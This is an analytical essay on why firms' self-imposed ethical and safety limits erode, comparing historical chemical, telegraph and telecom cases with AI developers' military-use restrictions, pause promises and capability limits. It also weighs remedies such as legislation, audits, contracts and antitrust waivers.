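A might answer that full safeguards would take months to build, and that by then it would have lost its influence over B and C. In this example, relaxing A's safeguards makes the outcome 3 points worse. A would have to persuade one careless competitor to become careful just to offset that.

Rival clauses also make each firm's safeguards depend on the least reliable firm. Suppose three firms, A, B and C, each have a 10 per cent chance in any year of releasing a model with weak safeguards for unrelated reasons of their own. If no firm's promise depends on what the others do, B has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing. If every firm relaxes its safeguards whenever another does, the chance that all three lapse is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. B is then nearly three times as likely to lapse, although its managers are as careful as before.

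Firms that make such promises could all relax their safeguards because one of them misjudged a rival. If firm A wrongly concludes that firm C's safeguards are weak and relaxes its own, firm B can cite A's decision to justify doing the same, and C can then cite both. A's managers would be judging C without being able to inspect its systems, and they would profit from finding it careless.

Promises like Anthropic's can also fail without any firm breaking its word. If all three firms promised to be careful only once they had strong evidence that the other two were, each could wait for the others to provide it. All three might end up with good safeguards, but they might also continue with weak ones.

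### Anthropic delays a training run

Nine months after giving up its general promise to pause, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy does not appear to have required. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

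*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

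Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are close together and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller figure for the effect on the technology. The median estimate of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two to three days later, though the group suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run and continued the rest of its research.

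The delay was mainly for security work, and the estimate does not measure its security benefit. Six weeks of that work could prevent the theft of a dangerous model even if the model arrived almost on schedule. But if Anthropic's other research makes up for most of the lost time, the company has probably fallen behind its competitors by less than six weeks, which would make the delay a smaller sacrifice than Amodei's description suggests.

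The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

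Amodei wants legislation to impose a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, on all frontier developers. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project disagrees and wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international agreement. But even this pause would depend on a rival, though a country instead of a company. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

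OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One limit would be based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but warn that developers could game the measure. A common limit would at least spare a careful firm from pausing alone, although antitrust law may restrict what competitors can agree to.

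### Moonshot removes hacking data

Before the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it made the model worse at hacking. Like Meta, Moonshot lets anyone download its models' weights, so it had to act before the release. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without these precautions.

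Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 per cent. The company therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have released. This was still a real sacrifice for a firm trying to catch up with American developers, since customers also want models that can find flaws in their own software.

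Moonshot may have been preparing for new rules as well as acting on principle. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. If those rules take effect, part of Moonshot's self-imposed limit could become a legal requirement.

Moonshot's limit also depends on its rivals, although it has no explicit clause about them. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. If another developer publishes a model better at hacking, the frontier moves, and Moonshot could release an equally capable model without breaking its word.

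## Which conditions went with erosion

Moonshot's limit on hacking ability is weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether it will last. The table compares sixteen limits from the earlier cases. DuPont and Anthropic have two rows each because they each kept one limit and gave up or cut back another. Some rows cover several firms that gave the same answer to the same request. Junkers, Opel and Dow have no row because there is no good evidence that they ever had a limit on arms work.

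| Firm | Limit and kind | Who could change it | Limit public? | Substitute supplier | Legal power | Secret request? | Cost of holding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright and Wilson, 1915 | No direct part in war (moral) | Board | No | Unclear | Seizure possible | No | War orders, with exports blocked | Dropped |
| Brunner Mond, 1915 | No TNT work among houses (safety) | Managers | No | None in time | Seizure possible, perhaps used | Unclear | Unclear | Dropped, or overridden |
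| DuPont, 1942–89 | No profit from nuclear weapons (reputational) | Company and government together | Yes, after the war | Not relevant | None used | At first | The profit | Held |
| DuPont, 1946–50 | No return to bomb work (reputational) | Board | Known to the government | General Electric, with a delay | None used | At first | Little | Dropped |
| RCA and ITT, 1945 | Private telegrams (customer protection) | Executives | Yes, mostly as law | None for their traffic | None used | Yes | Little | Dropped |
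| Western Union, 1945 | Private telegrams (customer protection) | Executives | Yes, mostly as law | None for its traffic | None used | Yes | Little | Narrowed |
| AT&T and other carriers, 2001 | Private call data (customer protection) | Executives | Yes, partly as law | None for their traffic | None used until 2006 | Yes | Little | Dropped |
| Qwest, 2001–02 | Private call data (customer protection) | Executives | Yes, partly as law | None for its records | None used | Yes | Perhaps contracts | Probably held |
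| Monsanto, 1972 | No PCBs for some uses (safety) | Managers | Known to officials | Other materials, it said | DPA used | Not publicised | Small | Overridden |
| Mobay and Occidental, 1990 | No sales for nerve gas (moral, reputational) | Managers | Yes | None at home | DPA threatened | No | Small | Held |
| SpaceX, 2022–26 | No offensive strikes using Starlink (moral) | Musk | Yes | None viable | None used | Partly | Public criticism | Held, unevenly |
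| Google, 2018–25 | No weapons or abusive surveillance (moral) | Executives | Yes | Yes | None used | No | Defence orders | Dropped |
| OpenAI, 2024–26 | No military use (safety) | Executives | Yes | Yes | None used | No | Defence orders | Narrowed |
| Meta, 2024 | No military use of Llama (moral or safety) | Executives | Yes | Yes | None used | No | Little revenue | Narrowed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (moral, safety) | Executives | Yes | OpenAI, Google | DPA threatened, risk designation used | No | $200 million agreement and other business | Held |
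| Anthropic, 2023–26 | Pause if safeguards fall behind (safety) | The company | Yes | Rival developers | None used | No | Its place in the race | Narrowed |

Firms dropped or narrowed ten of these limits, held five and lost one to a government order. Two of the outcomes are debatable. The government may in effect have overridden Brunner Mond, and a critic could count SpaceX's limit as narrowed because of Starshield.

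In fifteen of the sixteen rows, the firm could change the limit without anyone else's consent. The exception is DuPont's one-dollar fee, which DuPont could not have raised without the government's agreement and kept to for more than forty years. This fits the commitment problem, but it is only one case, and firms also kept four limits that they were free to drop.

### Cases chosen for their outcome

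Comparing famous cases can mislead. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested a popular theory that repressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. Scholars had based it on a few fast-growing countries, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, that all tightly controlled their workers. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among East Asian countries but 7 per cent across the developing world, where more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly.

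Corporate limits present the same problem. Suppose 100 firms come under pressure, and 70 keep their limits while 30 drop them. If journalists and historians record 15 of the failures but only 5 of the successes, erosion will seem to happen in 75 per cent of cases, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

Some firms refuse quietly. In the early 1980s, large chemical companies turned down the Pentagon's requests for nerve gas ingredients, and few people remember it. Two companies stayed out of the NSA's surveillance programme after 2001, and they are known only as Companies F and G, the labels used in a draft of an internal report.

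The sixteen cases therefore cannot show how often limits fail, but they can show that a condition is not necessary for erosion, if a limit eroded without it, or not sufficient, if a limit held despite it.

Even these tests depend partly on what people with a stake in the outcome said about their motives, and a firm's motives are usually harder to establish than its actions. Brunner Mond described its reluctance after the Silvertown explosion, Nacchio described his refusal while appealing a conviction, and Anthropic has been explaining its principles while suing the government.

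In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that competition can weaken ethical oversight even at companies with elaborate procedures for it. "Ethics suppression" is Frimpong's term for oversight that formally exists but has little effect on decisions. Working alone, Frimpong coded company documents, press reports and academic studies under five headings, including whether ethical concerns could delay a product. Frimpong acknowledges that the lack of interviews and internal records is a weakness.

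The choice of companies is a more serious weakness. The study included only companies that had a documented controversy or internal dispute and faced strong competition. It therefore has no company under weak competition to compare with these four, and none that clearly preserved its reviewers' authority. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated the company as an example of the same problem. The study usefully distinguishes having an ethics team from letting that team stop a product, but it is poor evidence that competition causes limits to erode.

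### Orders, threats and substitutes

Oliver's influential 1991 article *Strategic responses to institutional processes* describes how organisations deal with outside pressure. Oliver wrote that their behaviour may range "from passive conformity to active resistance" (quoted in Voinea and van Kranenburg, *Feeling the Squeeze*, 2018). The five responses Oliver identified are acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation (Gutiérrez Rincón, *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands*). DuPont's decision to make plutonium for a dollar was a compromise, for example, and Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 was defiance.

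Oliver named ten features of a situation that affect how an organisation responds to pressure. They include how far the organisation depends on whoever is applying the pressure, whether the demand conflicts with its goals, whether the law backs the demand, and how many other organisations have already complied. According to *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* (2022), an essay on the theory, Oliver expected legal coercion to make organisations comply.

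Legal coercion explains few of the failures here. A government order accounts for one lost limit, or two if Brunner Mond is counted. Mobay, Occidental and Anthropic all held out when officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), while Google, OpenAI and Meta relaxed their limits without any such threat. But a power can matter even if nobody uses it, and Albright and Wilson's directors might have voted differently if the government had been unable to seize their works.

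The best comparison for judging the effect of legal power is between Monsanto and the two companies that refused to supply the nerve gas ingredient, Mobay and Occidental. The same law applied to all three, but the government used it only against Monsanto, so the law's existence cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Publicity, a moral objection and an international campaign against chemical weapons all favored Mobay and Occidental, and the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

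A substitute supplier gives the government less reason to compel a firm, but gives the firm's managers more reason to fear losing business. In seven of the sixteen rows, a substitute was available, if only after a delay, and of those seven limits only Anthropic's restrictions on the military held. In another seven rows there was no adequate substitute, and three of those limits held. Of the remaining two, it is unclear whether there was a substitute for Albright and Wilson, and the question does not apply to DuPont's fee.

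This difference could easily be due to chance. If four successes fell at random among fourteen cases, the group with substitutes would get one or none about 28 per cent of the time. Google, OpenAI and Meta were also watching one another, so they are closer to one episode than to three independent cases. The table only weakly supports the idea that substitutes encourage erosion, and Anthropic's restrictions are a clear exception.

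### Money, rivals and the people in charge

Albright and Wilson is the best example of a commercially weak firm dropping its limit. Its exports had stopped and it could not afford a dividend. But Google was one of the richest companies in the world when it dropped its pledge, and AT&T did not need the NSA's money. Qwest, which was in serious financial trouble and hoped for government contracts, probably kept its limit.

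Fear of falling behind competitors fits more of the cases. It was probably a reason for Google's decision, and Anthropic openly gave it as a reason for narrowing its promise to pause. Oliver expected organisations to comply more readily once others had done so. ITT, for example, gave way after the army suggested that it would be the only company to refuse. *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* questions this prediction, arguing that a firm that refuses faces less aggressive pushback when the others have complied voluntarily. The NSA did leave F and G alone. Anthropic is another counterexample to Oliver's prediction, since it refused after Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

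Oliver's theory is useful here as a checklist, but there are too few cases to test it. Even if each of the ten features is recorded only as present or absent, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the table has sixteen rows.

Pache and Santos, two management scholars, extended the theory in 2010 by asking which sides of a conflict have supporters inside the organisation. Gutiérrez Rincón noted that there was no evidence that their complete model could predict outcomes, but the idea fits some of these firms well. At Albright and Wilson, the opponents of war work left the board. At Google, thousands of employees helped end a contract in 2018, but by 2025 job cuts had weakened their position.

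A limit that depends on one or two people is not necessarily fragile, because new people can strengthen it as well as weaken it. William Arthur Albright's objection did not last long at his firm after he resigned. But Qwest reportedly kept refusing after Nacchio left, and the managers who ended Western Union International's copying of telegrams had inherited the practice from others. At SpaceX, where Musk can overrule everyone else, relying on one person has made the limit unpredictable more than it has weakened it.

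Google and Anthropic faced the same customer and many of the same competitors. Their stated positions in 2026 were closer than they appear in the table, which lists Google's limit as dropped and Anthropic's as held. Anthropic had already conceded all but two of its restrictions, and Google's contract reportedly excludes much the same two uses. The larger difference is that Anthropic accepted a heavy loss rather than change its terms, while Google has not had to make that choice.

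Comparing two limits within Anthropic removes more of the other differences. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth threatened the company, it published a narrower version of its promise to pause. The same leaders, with the same finances, kept the restrictions but weakened the promise. Keeping the restrictions put a large amount of business at risk, but Anthropic could go on developing its models. With a long pause, it could have lost its place among the leading developers. This suggests that managers may accept a large financial loss more readily than falling behind in the technology. However, this is only one company, and competition had not yet forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

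### Secrecy with official assurances

Three of the four telecom cases in the table ended in erosion. In each, officials made a secret request, and the companies relied on, or expected, assurances that they would not suffer for agreeing. The executives did not have to defend their decision to customers and had some reason to think they would never have to defend it in court.

Qwest received much the same request as the other carriers after September 2001, under the same secrecy and during the same emergency. The main known difference is that someone at Qwest, either Nacchio or the general counsel, would not proceed without legal process. If AT&T was one of the two companies that the NSA's inspector general describes as volunteering, it probably offered its help before the president authorised the programme.

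Qwest's refusal shows that erosion is not inevitable under secrecy and official pressure. The case is weaker evidence about what makes a company resist, because accounts of the refusal conflict. Limits also erode in public, as they did at Google, OpenAI and Meta, although OpenAI did not announce its change at the time.

DuPont's wartime agreement was also secret, and the government promised to cover the company's losses. DuPont still kept its limit on profit because the agreement fixed its fee. The telegraph companies, by contrast, received assurances that protected them if they broke their limit.

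### Vague wording and gradual steps

DuPont's one-dollar fee was the most precise limit in the table, and DuPont kept to it. Other firms used vaguer wording, which lets a company change what it permits without changing what it has published. Google could debate whether software that identified a vehicle would "directly" facilitate injury, and OpenAI's principles allow autonomous targeting with "appropriate" human authorisation.

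But precise wording did not protect every limit. Google's bans on weapons and surveillance were the easiest parts of its pledge for outsiders to check, and it deleted both. Anthropic's original promise to pause was also fairly clear. Yet Anthropic kept its two restrictions on the military, which left a lot of room for argument about what counted as mass surveillance. A company is more likely to have to rewrite a precise limit in public, which at least lets customers and employees see the change.

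Firms in these cases often moved gradually. Albright and Wilson supplied phosphate to the Admiralty before filling grenades, and DuPont returned to nuclear weapons work as an adviser before building a new plant. Google took cloud contracts from intelligence agencies years before it dropped its pledge. Each step may have made the next easier to justify.

Such steps are easy to find after a limit has failed, however, so a fair test must also include firms that took the first steps and then stopped. Anthropic supplied intelligence agencies, relaxed its civilian rules for them and offered further concessions, but refused the last one. Western Union let the army copy some telegrams in 1945 but never gave it the unrestricted access that RCA and ITT did. The carriers that joined the NSA's programme in 2001 agreed within days, without a long series of concessions.

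### Outside rules and Responsible Care

Mobay and Occidental refused to sell chemicals for nerve gas when governments were negotiating to get rid of it. Brunner Mond had no comparable support, because the law exempted TNT from the rules on where explosives factories could operate. Google, OpenAI and Meta likewise relaxed their limits when no law required their competitors to adopt similar ones.

A law is not enough to preserve a company's limits if the government itself asks the company to ignore it. The telegraph companies had a legal duty to protect messages, but the officials who might have enforced it wanted the telegrams. The Commerce Department approved Monsanto's policy, then ordered the company to make an exception. Anthropic, however, kept its restrictions even though no law required them.

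Firms can also write common rules for their industry. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, created the Responsible Care programme. Favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent over the 1980s, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. When economists first measured the results, the association had not expelled any member for breaking the rules.

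King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Firms that polluted more than others of their kind were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. After 1990, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members.

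The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving too. King and Lenox also measured each firm's improvement relative to others in its line of business. Members again did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for permanent differences between firms. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make their emissions look higher.

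Later work used methods meant to account for firms choosing whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list it, along with King and Lenox's study, among those that found such programmes counter-productive. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reached a more favourable result about safety. The results may differ because an accident damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

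King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in the American nuclear power industry, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. Nuclear power had fewer companies and less competition, and its industry body could call on a government regulator. The body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a company, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside threats and impartial checks among the features of effective programmes. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

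The research supports the idea that a shared rule needs someone outside the firms to enforce it, but it measures something different from most of the limits in the table. Cutting pollution takes years of spending that outsiders find hard to observe, while refusing to sell one chemical to the army is a single decision that the army notices at once. That may be why Mobay and Occidental could keep a promise about nerve gas without an enforcer at about the time the chemical industry was adopting Responsible Care, a weak programme on pollution. An AI developer's promise to keep improving its safeguards is more like Responsible Care, while a refusal to supply a particular military use is more like the two companies' decisions.

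### Keeping the limit and preventing the harm

Some conditions that help a firm keep its limit also make the limit less effective. DuPont's refusal of profit cost the government nothing, and the NSA could manage without Qwest. Anthropic's refusal denied the Pentagon a model it valued, but only until other developers supplied replacements.

A refusal prevents more harm when the firm has something others cannot supply in time, such as thionyl chloride in 1990 or Starlink in 2022. Governments have the strongest reason to compel such firms, but Mobay and Occidental kept their limits, and SpaceX kept its limits unevenly.

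Control after the sale matters too. SpaceX can disconnect a terminal, whereas Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon was obeying its restrictions.

A limit that a firm narrows can prevent more harm than one it keeps in full. Western Union's narrowed limit still kept most of its American customers' telegrams from the NSA. DuPont kept its limit on profit, but this did not reduce the number of bombs.

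## Ways to make an AI developer's limits last

Mobay and Occidental could state their limit by naming a chemical and a weapon. An AI developer sells the same model to hospitals, banks and armies for thousands of tasks, so its limit has to describe uses, such as mass surveillance, and the developer and its customers can disagree about what it covers.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change or withdraw it after the sale, as SpaceX can with Starlink. It can also read requests, which reveal more about the customers' purpose than a drone's speed does. It loses this control if the customer installs the model on its own classified network, as the Pentagon did with Claude, or if anyone can download the weights.

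The biggest difference is the number of substitutes. The army had only two domestic sources of thionyl chloride in 1990, while the Pentagon could choose among several close competitors to Claude in 2026. Even if every leading American developer had refused, the Pentagon could have downloaded the best open-weight models, which were only some months behind. One developer's refusal will therefore usually delay a use rather than prevent it.

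### Laws that ban a use for every supplier

If the law bans a use that a firm refuses to allow, the firm's American competitors must refuse it too, so the firm no longer loses that work to them. The ban also narrows every "any lawful use" clause, because the use is no longer lawful.

Such a law might have prevented the Silvertown disaster. If the government had ended TNT's exemption from the Explosives Act before the war, Brunner Mond would have needed a licence to purify TNT among houses. But ministers desperate for shells might have granted the licence or suspended the rule.

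In March 2026, less than three weeks after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would ban the Defense Department from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, spying on Americans with AI, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026). The bill restricts the department itself, so it would apply whichever company supplied the model.

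A weaker version has gone further in Congress. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its annual defence bill (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. For other weapons it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's existing directive that has never had a clear definition. The committee added some more specific requirements, including that people be able to supervise and stop a system and that the system keep records of how it selected its targets.

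The draft would also ban the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang notes that the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in competing Democratic bills.

The Senate text permits more than Anthropic's restriction on weapons did, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But if the text became law, the Pentagon could not remove the requirement for human judgement on its own when it rewrites its directive, as President Trump told it to do in June. The law would also set a minimum for contracts like OpenAI's, which require human control only where law or policy does.

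The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. It requires the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

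Any such ban would still need officials willing to enforce it, which the law protecting telegrams lacked in 1945.

### Disclosure, audits and resident evaluators

Three states have passed laws on safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

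These laws make it harder for a developer to quietly ignore its framework, but they do not stop it from rewriting the framework. SB 53 allows changes as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own rules will not object if the company loosens them.

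A similar law on usage policies would have required OpenAI to explain why it removed the words "military and warfare" in January 2024, a change it left journalists to discover. The existing state laws would not have applied because they cover a developer's own safety precautions. Google explained its 2025 policy change but still dropped its ban on weapons. Disclosure helps most when customers or employees can punish a company for what it discloses.

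Outside evaluators could work inside the company all year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed giving them "employee-like access" to check whether developers keep their safety commitments, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun. In November Amodei included the idea in an outline for federal legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

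Evaluators would have helped RCA and ITT, which never found out what the NSA was doing with their customers' telegrams. But evaluators also need the power to stop work, or must report to someone who has it. Three weeks before the Silvertown explosion, a government inspection found TNT on the floor, but the plant kept running.

### Contracts and ownership

A firm can write its limit into a contract that neither side can change alone. DuPont did this successfully with its one-dollar fee. If the telegraph companies had required a contract that restricted the NSA to foreign governments' messages and let them check compliance, they might have discovered its watch list of Americans. However, a buyer that dislikes a term can go to another supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

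A developer could also sign contracts that require it to pay its civilian customers if it drops a limit. If 200 customers were each owed $100,000, the developer would have to pay $20 million, which would outweigh a $15 million gain from dropping the limit. The directors could not cancel the payments without the customers' consent. But the payments would not stop a developer that could earn $100 million, and American courts often refuse to enforce penalties far larger than the customer's loss. If the government used the Defense Production Act, the act would protect the developer from having to pay.

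A company's corporate structure can also make a limit harder to remove. Dubach explains in *Two Anthropics* that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public benefit alongside shareholder returns. This lets directors refuse profitable work but doesn't require them to. They could argue that keeping up with careless competitors also benefits the public.

A veto over one named rule would be stronger. If Albright and Wilson's constitution had given William Arthur Albright such a veto, the other directors could not have accepted the grenade order over his objection, though the government could still have seized the works. How well a veto protects the rule also depends on who holds it next, and William Arthur's shares went to the director keenest on weapons research.

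Founders can adopt a rule that entrenches ethical limits more easily than a company with thousands of shareholders can. In 1971, for example, less than 3 per cent of Dow's shareholders supported a limit on napalm. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, would probably find it easier to entrench its limits before the sale than after.

### Joint commitments and antitrust law

If all three telegraph companies had agreed in 1945 to insist on a subpoena, ITT would have had less reason to give in to the army. AI developers could try to reassure one another with a similar agreement.

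AI developers have already made joint promises to the White House. Seven companies made voluntary commitments in July 2023, and eight more joined that September (White House, 2023, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*). On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord recommends internal controls, a dedicated team to manage them, outside auditors and an independent board committee (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

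Using outside auditors would improve on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members assessed themselves in its early years. But the accord is voluntary, and Amodei called it only "a start".

A binding agreement to pause development could be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. A joint pause could be treated this way because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

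The legal risk of a pause depends on how the developers arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that the others pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause. The risk is much higher if they sign a formal agreement, and somewhere in between if each has a separate contract with the same auditor. Verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

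Courts may not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more lenient about a risk of catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

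If developers jointly refused to supply the Pentagon with AI for mass surveillance, they would face a similar question, because competitors would be agreeing to withhold a service from a customer.

### The September lawsuit and the waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for common limits on the pace of AI and a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported his proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

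The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), so Anthropic's six-week delay in November would seem acceptable to them. They may struggle to show that executives who publicly endorsed an essay had agreed to do anything in particular. But the suit shows that developers can be sued before they sign any pause agreement.

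Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting safety work. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law with the Justice Department, opposed an exemption more strongly. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. He thought they were asking for protection from new competitors.

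Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies could use a safety agreement to protect their lead. The argument is strongest against a broad exemption, which AI companies have requested from Congress and regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. It is weaker against permission to share safety test results.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. Companies could request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. They lack general guidance because the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) pointed out in comments to a new official inquiry.

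Guidance would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but unlikely in the near term. If Congress required every developer to stop at a certain level of capability, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring.

### Executives and elected governments

The main objection to these private limits, which Hegseth raised against Anthropic's, is that unelected executives should not restrict what an elected government may lawfully do. The objection applies even if the executives are right about surveillance. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help defend an ally its owner dislikes, and Ukraine already depends on what Musk will allow.

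The objection also becomes stronger as the limit becomes harder to change. If every leading developer adopted the same limit and gave outside trustees a veto over changing it, the companies would have created something close to a law that nobody had voted for and that the next Congress could not simply repeal.

People who want tighter regulation of AI make a similar argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace of development, and points out that his company is winning the race.

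Developers can reply that a seller is free to turn down a sale. Anthropic did not try to stop the government from buying other models, so it limited only what the Pentagon could do with Claude. This reply is good when there are close substitutes, but much weaker for a sole supplier, whose refusal can work as a veto. Congress also restricted sellers' freedom to refuse when it passed the Defense Production Act.

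Conscience is a better reason for an individual to refuse work than for a company to do so. William Arthur Albright should not have had to help make grenades, and an engineer should be able to refuse to work on an autonomous weapon. But either could resign, and their right to do so does not settle whether everyone else at the company must refuse too. Executives can also present a commercial decision as a matter of conscience.

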